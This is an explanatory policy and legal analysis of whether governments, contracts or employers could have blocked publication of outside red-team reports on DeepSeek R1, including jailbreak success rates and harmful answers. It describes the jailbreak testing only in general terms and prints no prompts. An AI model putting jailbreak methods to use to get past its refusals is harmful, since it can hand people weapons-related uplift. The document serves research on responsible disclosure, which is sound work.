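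It is not publicly known what led to that decision. The policy's explanation, as quoted by 每日经济新闻, is that more and more research suggests advanced general-purpose models may be able to cause large-scale harm. It refers to the field as a whole, and the published quotations mention no outside test of DeepSeek's models. The company's competitors were moving in the same direction. 刘 noted that in November OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January.

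DeepSeek is not known to have publicly credited an outside finding with changing how it trains or releases its models. It came closest in its reply to CERT/CC, but there it only promised improvement. The clearest sign of outside influence is the set of red lines that DeepSeek borrowed for its policy. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also now justifies publishing weights partly by arguing in the policy that open weights let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, as the testers of January 2025 had done without being asked.

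## Which legal powers could have reached the testers

No authority appears to have asked any of the testers of early 2025 to withhold anything. Several governments have laws that can block the publication of information, but each applies only under certain conditions, and almost nothing in the reports on R1 met those conditions.

### American secrecy law

Seven of the nine security firms were American, and so was Anthropic, so American law could reach more of the early testers than any other country's. The government's general power to classify information rests on a presidential order, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets four conditions. An authorized official must make the decision, the subject must fall into one of eight categories, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The order also covers only information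 that "is owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. Energy Department rules in the Code of Federal Regulations still cited the order in August 2026.

A correct answer from R1 about biological weapons would fit the category for weapons of mass destruction, one of the eight, but it would normally not meet the condition on government ownership. Cisco's researchers, for example, took requests from a public collection and sent them to a Chinese company's model.

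If the University of Pennsylvania had held a federal grant, only researchers who believed their results needed classifying would have had to protect them and send them to the responsible agency. The agency would then have had 30 days to decide, and could have classified the results only if all four conditions held. Obama's order also barred officials from classifying anything to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so nobody could lawfully have used it to spare Meta embarrassment over the 96% that Cisco reported for Llama.

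The order could matter more for Anthropic, which has worked with the US nuclear weapons agency on tests of its own models. If an agency wrote some of the questions, or had someone write them on its behalf, it could classify them, and Anthropic would have to keep them secret. It is not public whether any agency was involved in the biological questions Amodei described. If Anthropic wrote them on its own, it was free to publish them and chose not to.

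Information about nuclear weapons comes under a separate and much stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act. The U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions* defines the restricted data as "all data concerning" the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". The restriction applies even if the government neither owns the data nor paid for them. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes such data as "born classified", meaning that they are restricted from the moment someone produces them. A private person could work out a restricted fact and then have no right to share it or even keep it.

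Today's rules are a little milder in practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify privately produced data, and only in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly but need not give details. Officials must consider whether the information is already widely known, and must leave it unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The department first adopted such a rule in 1998, and Quist questioned whether the Act allowed that much discretion. The department first used its power to classify private data in June 2001, on a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

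If one of Cisco's 50 requests had concerned the design of a nuclear weapon, and R1 had answered with a correct detail missing from the open literature, Cisco would have held restricted data. It might not have known this, because only someone with access to the secret could confirm that the answer was right. The Code of Federal Regulations limits the rule on restricted data to information "privately generated by persons in the United States", so the rule would not have covered KELA, which is in Israel. It is also arguable who generates an answer when an American types the question and a Chinese model writes the reply.

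None of the published tests is known to have produced such an answer. Enkrypt AI's CBRN category has "nuclear" in its name, but the company said its requests dealt with chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. No similar law covers biology, the subject that worried Amodei most. The Energy Department's rules presume that basic biology, chemistry and medicine are unclassified.

Section 842(p) of the US federal criminal code makes it a crime to distribute instructions for weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent federal crime, or to give them to someone the distributor knows intends to use them that way. A security firm that publishes a screenshot to warn customers has no such intent and does not know of any particular reader who does.

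### Court orders against publication

If the government cannot classify something, it can still ask a judge for an order blocking its publication, known as a prior restraint. American courts almost always refuse. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let two newspapers go on publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against such orders.

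The closest precedent for a report on dangerous technology is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), in which a federal court in Wisconsin barred a magazine from printing the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote it, had no access to classified documents, and the magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent person could find the same facts in public sources. The judge accepted that some of the facts were public, but thought that recognizing the relevant ones and putting them together took skill. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, stated in an affidavit that the public literature did not contain the design described in the article.

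Warren considered what testers of AI models now call uplift. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it might let a medium-sized country move faster by avoiding "blind alleys". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, he reasoned, but a later court could correct that, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

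He gave three reasons for deciding differently from the Supreme Court in 1971. The Pentagon Papers described events three to twenty years in the past. The government had shown little harm from them beyond embarrassment. The third difference, which he called the most vital, was that a specific law now applied, the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids disclosing restricted data "with reason to believe" that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

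A request to stop the reports on R1 would have been weak on every one of these points. Publishing a 100% success rate discloses no technical details. KELA's sample answers came closer to doing so, but some of the jailbreaks it used had been public for about two years, and Anthropic later told the White House that R1 had shown no direct capabilities relevant to national security. The government would also have had no law like the Atomic Energy Act to rely on for biological or chemical subjects.

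The government would have had its strongest case against a tester about to publish a correct and complete answer on a dangerous pathogen. Warren relayed a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction "that ought not be published". The federation recommended that the two sides settle such disputes between themselves, away from "the glare of a judicial spotlight".

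The order did not keep the information secret. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. The Progressive*, other newspapers published it, the government dropped its case, and the magazine printed its article in November 1979, about eight months after the judge's first order. No higher court ruled on whether the judge was right. Quist writes that this was the only time the government went to court over restricted data against a private party that refused to comply.

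Other publishers had complied. In March 1950 the government asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article about the hydrogen bomb, also by Bethe. The magazine cut them and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies already printed. The request worked because one publisher held all the copies. In January 2025 a government trying to suppress the finding that R1 had weak refusals would have needed similar cooperation from every security firm and university with a copy of the model.

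### Export controls and the order of June 2026

Export controls can apply to information as well as goods. An American company may need a licence to send certain technical data abroad, even by email. But the controls do not apply to published information, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* defines as information made "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Cisco's blog post therefore needed no licence, even though people abroad could read it. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that a researcher sends to a foreign co-author or editor, if the aim is to publish it.

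Some careful testers limit access to their work. FAR.AI, for example, offered to demonstrate its altered R1 only on request. If a tester shares a model or an unredacted answer with one trusted person abroad and does not intend to publish it, the exclusion does not apply, and the tester would need to check whether the content is on the control list. Oddly, posting the same content publicly would require no such check.

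The Code of Federal Regulations controls two kinds of material even when they are published: certain encryption software, and computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The rule on gun files shows that regulators can single out a narrow kind of published information when they think it dangerous enough. As of August 2026, they had made no such rule for jailbreaks or for a model's answers about weapons.

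President Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out computer attacks. The government will produce the test results itself, so it can keep them secret under the ordinary classification rules. Developers can also voluntarily give officials access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

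The White House ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order places no duty on outsiders who test a model and publish what they find. If the order had existed in January 2025, the National Security Agency could have tested R1 and kept the results secret, but Cisco could still have published its own.

### Europe and Israel

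The Spanish team was subject to the European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021, which controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulation covers electronic transfers to people outside the EU, but exempts basic scientific research and information that is "in the public domain". European law is less clear than American law about publishing something for the first time, because the public-domain exemption describes information that is already available.

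A Dutch case shows that the difference can matter. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing bird flu research in an American journal. He got the licence under protest. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether the requirement was lawful.

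In theory, Spanish officials could have asked Arrieta and colleagues to apply for a licence before releasing R1's answers, but only if the officials had found an answer containing listed technology, such as specific know-how for producing a controlled pathogen. Most of the team's 14 subjects had nothing to do with weapons, and the control lists don't cover answers that are merely offensive or irresponsible. The Spanish constitution also forbids prior censorship, and only a court can order the seizure of a publication.

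Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation" to keep information they obtain in that role confidential. An expert whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model would have to keep its trade secrets and any information that affects public security confidential. The rule does not cover a university team that downloads a model for its own research, even if an EU programme helps to pay for the work. Article 78 did not apply to anyone until August 2025.

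Two of the nine security firms, KELA and Adversa AI, were Israeli. Unlike most democracies, Israel has a military censor who can stop a publication in advance. Since a 1989 Supreme Court judgment, the censor has been able to do so only when publication is nearly certain to cause real harm to state security. A report about a Chinese chatbot seems very unlikely to have met that standard. Israel's export controls on dual-use technology use international lists, which also exempt information in the public domain.

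### China's rules on software flaws

China's rules come closest to regulating this kind of report. Since September 2021, its regulations on security vulnerabilities in network products have applied to anyone in China who finds, collects or publishes flaws in software or hardware. A researcher must not publish a flaw before the product's maker has offered a fix. If the researcher thinks earlier publication is necessary, the researcher and the maker must assess it together and report to two government ministries. The researcher also must not exaggerate the danger, release tools made to exploit the flaw, or give unpublished details to foreigners other than the maker.

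These rules clearly cover an open database like the one Wiz found. A Chinese firm that had found it could not have published the details while the database was still exposed. It is much less clear whether the rules cover a model that answers harmful questions. The regulations are about security flaws in products, such as a coding mistake that lets an outsider in. When R1 answers a question it should have refused, the software is running as designed and no one has broken in. A jailbreak is a closer fit, because the user gets past a protection the developer built.

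If officials did treat a jailbreak as a vulnerability, the rule about waiting for a fix would be hard to apply to open weights, because a new version of R1 would not repair copies already downloaded. Officials might accept the new version as the fix, or they might decide that no fix existed and forbid publication indefinitely.

Ying and colleagues, who worked mainly in China, would have faced the most legal risk, because they reported successful jailbreaks and released their code. China Unicom's first study used questions without jailbreaks, so the rules probably would not have covered it on either reading. No official action against either team is known. Fangcun AI's 2026 report criticizing V4.1 Flash also suggests that Chinese groups can publish such findings.

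### Contracts, funders and employers

The testers' employers had more practical influence over them than any of these laws. Cisco's managers, for example, could have stopped the post of 31 January. An employer can block publication in advance without proving harm or going to court. Most of these employers were security firms, which wanted the publicity.

DeepSeek's contracts gave it very little power over the testers. Its terms of service banned probing its systems without permission, which may have covered KELA's work in the chat interface. DeepSeek could have closed KELA's account or sued for breach of contract, most likely in China, but by then the report would have been public. The MIT licence on the downloaded weights has no condition about testing, so Arrieta and colleagues did not need DeepSeek's permission to test them or publish the results.

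OpenAI had given the testers early access to o3-mini. A developer can attach conditions to that access, such as requiring testers to share their results before publishing them or to leave out certain details. This gives the developer control only over tests of its own model, and only until the model is available to everyone.

The universities' funders could have set similar conditions, such as a review of hazardous material before publication. But these conditions have to be in the funding agreement from the start, and few funders would have thought to include them in 2024, when they could not have known that R1 was coming. The nine security firms paid for their own tests, so no outside funder could have set conditions on them.

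People with security clearances face stricter limits. Americans with access to the most sensitive secrets usually sign an agreement to submit their writing to the government for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about Vietnam without permission. The Court took his earnings from the book, although the government did not claim the book revealed secrets. A tester with a clearance might therefore need approval to publish a report on R1 that a colleague without a clearance could publish freely.

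The owner of a hazardous set of test questions can decide who uses it and on what terms. SecureBio does this with several of its biology tests, and an agency could do it with classified questions. This works because testers cannot publish questions they never see. Others could still write similar questions, but that takes expert knowledge, and the people most able to write good ones usually understand why they should be careful with them.

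The table applies these powers to five of the testers. "No" means that the power did not cover the tester's report on DeepSeek.

| Power | Cisco and Pennsylvania | KELA | Arrieta and colleagues | China Unicom | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US classification order | Only for work the government owned or controlled | No | No | No | Only for questions or results the government produced or controlled |
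| Atomic Energy Act | Only nuclear data | No | No | No | Only nuclear data |
| US export controls | Not for published material | No | No | No | Not for published material |
| US court order | Only for grave and immediate harm | No | No | No | Only for grave and immediate harm |
| EU dual-use regulation | No | No | Possibly, for listed technology | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 78 | No | No | No | No | No |
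| Israeli censor | No | Only for near-certain harm to state security | No | No | No |
| China's vulnerability rules | No | No | No | Probably not, as its questions used no jailbreaks | No |
| DeepSeek's terms of service | Only if they used its service | Yes, but with little effect | No | Only if it used its service | Only if it used its service |
| Employer or owner | Yes | Yes | In principle | Yes, including the state | Yes |

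No public power in the table covered more than two of the five testers, and most of the entries depend on a condition that the reports did not meet. An American court might be able to reach a foreign firm more easily than the table suggests if the firm had staff or property in the United States, but the court would still need evidence of grave harm. The Chinese state had unusually strong power over China Unicom because, as the company's owner, it could have stopped the study without using any law on publication.

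### Why one silent tester is not enough

Even if every tester had wanted to be careful, just one could have made the results public. Suppose ten testers have found the same thing and each independently has a 90% chance of staying silent. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, several well-meaning people can each take a step that would affect everyone, such as publishing a dangerous result. Each person estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value of publishing is v, and each estimate differs from it by a random error. If F(x) is the chance that the error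 is at most x, one person stays silent with probability F(−v), and N independent people all stay silent with probability

F(−v)ᴺ.

When v is negative, everyone would be better off if nobody published. But as N grows, so does the chance that someone overestimates the benefits enough to publish anyway. The person who overestimates them most then decides for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' judgment, for example by talking first or acting only if most of the group agrees.

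The formula also shows that one country's law could have done little. The ten testers counted here are the nine security firms and the Spanish team. If an American order had silenced all seven American firms, two Israeli firms and the Spanish team would have remained. With a 90% chance of silence for each, the chance that all three stayed silent would have been 0.9³, or about 73%. Without any order, a 90% chance that all ten stayed silent would have required a probability of about 99% for each.

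The real testers did not decide independently, because they worked in the same weeks, read the same news and belonged to professions with shared habits. Suppose each tester stays silent with probability 0.99 when a shared norm is strong and 0.81 when it is weak, and the two cases are equally likely. The average for each tester is still 0.9, but the chance that all ten stay silent is about 51%, because their decisions tend to go the same way. Professional norms can therefore make it more likely that all ten stay silent than the simple calculation suggests.

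Competition, by contrast, can make silence less likely as the number of testers rises, because a security firm that knows its rivals are testing the same famous model has a reason to publish first. Once KELA had published, the other testers also had less reason to wait. This doesn't change the 35%, since one report was already out, but it does affect how many reports follow and how much detail they contain.

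The calculation also assumes that all ten testers hold the same hazardous information. That was true of the general finding that R1's refusals were weak, which any competent tester could discover in an afternoon and which users needed to know. But if only one tester has obtained a correct and unusual answer about a weapon and can recognize it, the chance of silence is 90%. Open weights make that answer less secure because other people can put the same question to the same model, though they would have to think of the question and be able to tell that the answer was right.

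### How much control was possible

Some people think that no authority could have controlled disclosure. Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, took a similar view of nuclear secrets in 1979, and Judge Warren quoted his statement that the country's security did not lie in "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy". The case for this view is stronger for the R1 tests. Howard Morland had to understand the physics of the hydrogen bomb to write his article for the magazine, while Cisco's test cost less than $50 and anyone with a copy of the model could run a similar one. No court or government had power over all the testers. Warren had only one magazine to restrain, a specific law to apply and the danger of hydrogen bombs to consider, and the information still came out within months.

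This argument is convincing for the main findings about R1, but it goes too far if it means that every detail is bound to come out. Amodei did not disclose any questions or answers. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had obtained instructions for a biological attack, but did not repeat them. Several testers kept hazardous details private, and nobody is known to have published them since.

That supports the more limited view that control can work for a few of the most dangerous details. The best historical evidence comes from physicists. Quist describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried from February 1939 to persuade colleagues to withhold their results on nuclear fission because he feared Germany would use them to build a bomb. The first attempt failed because communication with the leading French group broke down and the American scientists did not all agree.

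In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them. The committee sent sensitive papers only to a small group of researchers, and promised that the papers would be published later under their original dates so that the scientists who wrote them would still get credit. The government had not pushed for this. At a meeting that April, an admiral had told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

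Withholding the papers seems to have affected the German nuclear programme. One of them reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and gave up on graphite for the rest of the war. They turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it for key experiments. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American results.

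But conditions in 1940 were much better for secrecy than in 2025. Only a few laboratories could do the work, their scientists feared the same enemy, and they published in a handful of journals whose editors agreed to help. The testers of R1 published their findings on their own websites, without editors. A review committee for AI tests would therefore have to offer testers something in return for their cooperation, such as access to good questions or to experts who can judge whether an answer is dangerous. It could review only exact answers on a few subjects and leave the success rates alone. SecureBio and Anthropic already restrict their own material in much this way. Such a scheme's weakness is that it depends on the cooperation of even the most careless tester who has the information.

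A third group would argue for acting earlier, because only the developer had effective control, and only before release. DeepSeek could have tested R1 without its external filter, strengthened its refusals or kept the weights to itself. Until 20 January 2025 it held every copy, so a single decision would have been enough. OpenAI acted on this reasoning when it tested an altered gpt-oss before publishing the weights. The policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 also requires tests before release.

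This is the strongest of the three views about the harm that the model itself might do. Withholding a test report could only have made R1's weaknesses slightly harder to find, while better safety training could have removed some of them. But controlling a model does not let a developer control what outsiders write about it. If DeepSeek had delayed R1 by three months and improved its refusals, KELA and Cisco would still have tested the new version and been just as free to publish any jailbreak that worked, though they would probably have had less to report.

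Governments differ in their power over a model's release. The United States has no power to license one, and the order of June 2026 did not create it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but a recall cannot retrieve files that people have already downloaded. China was in the best position to act before R1's release, because DeepSeek's staff and computers were there. Its 2023 rules on generative AI already required a safety assessment for many services offered to the Chinese public, which gave officials a way to delay the app. But the rules did not clearly cover a company that only put a model's weights online for download.
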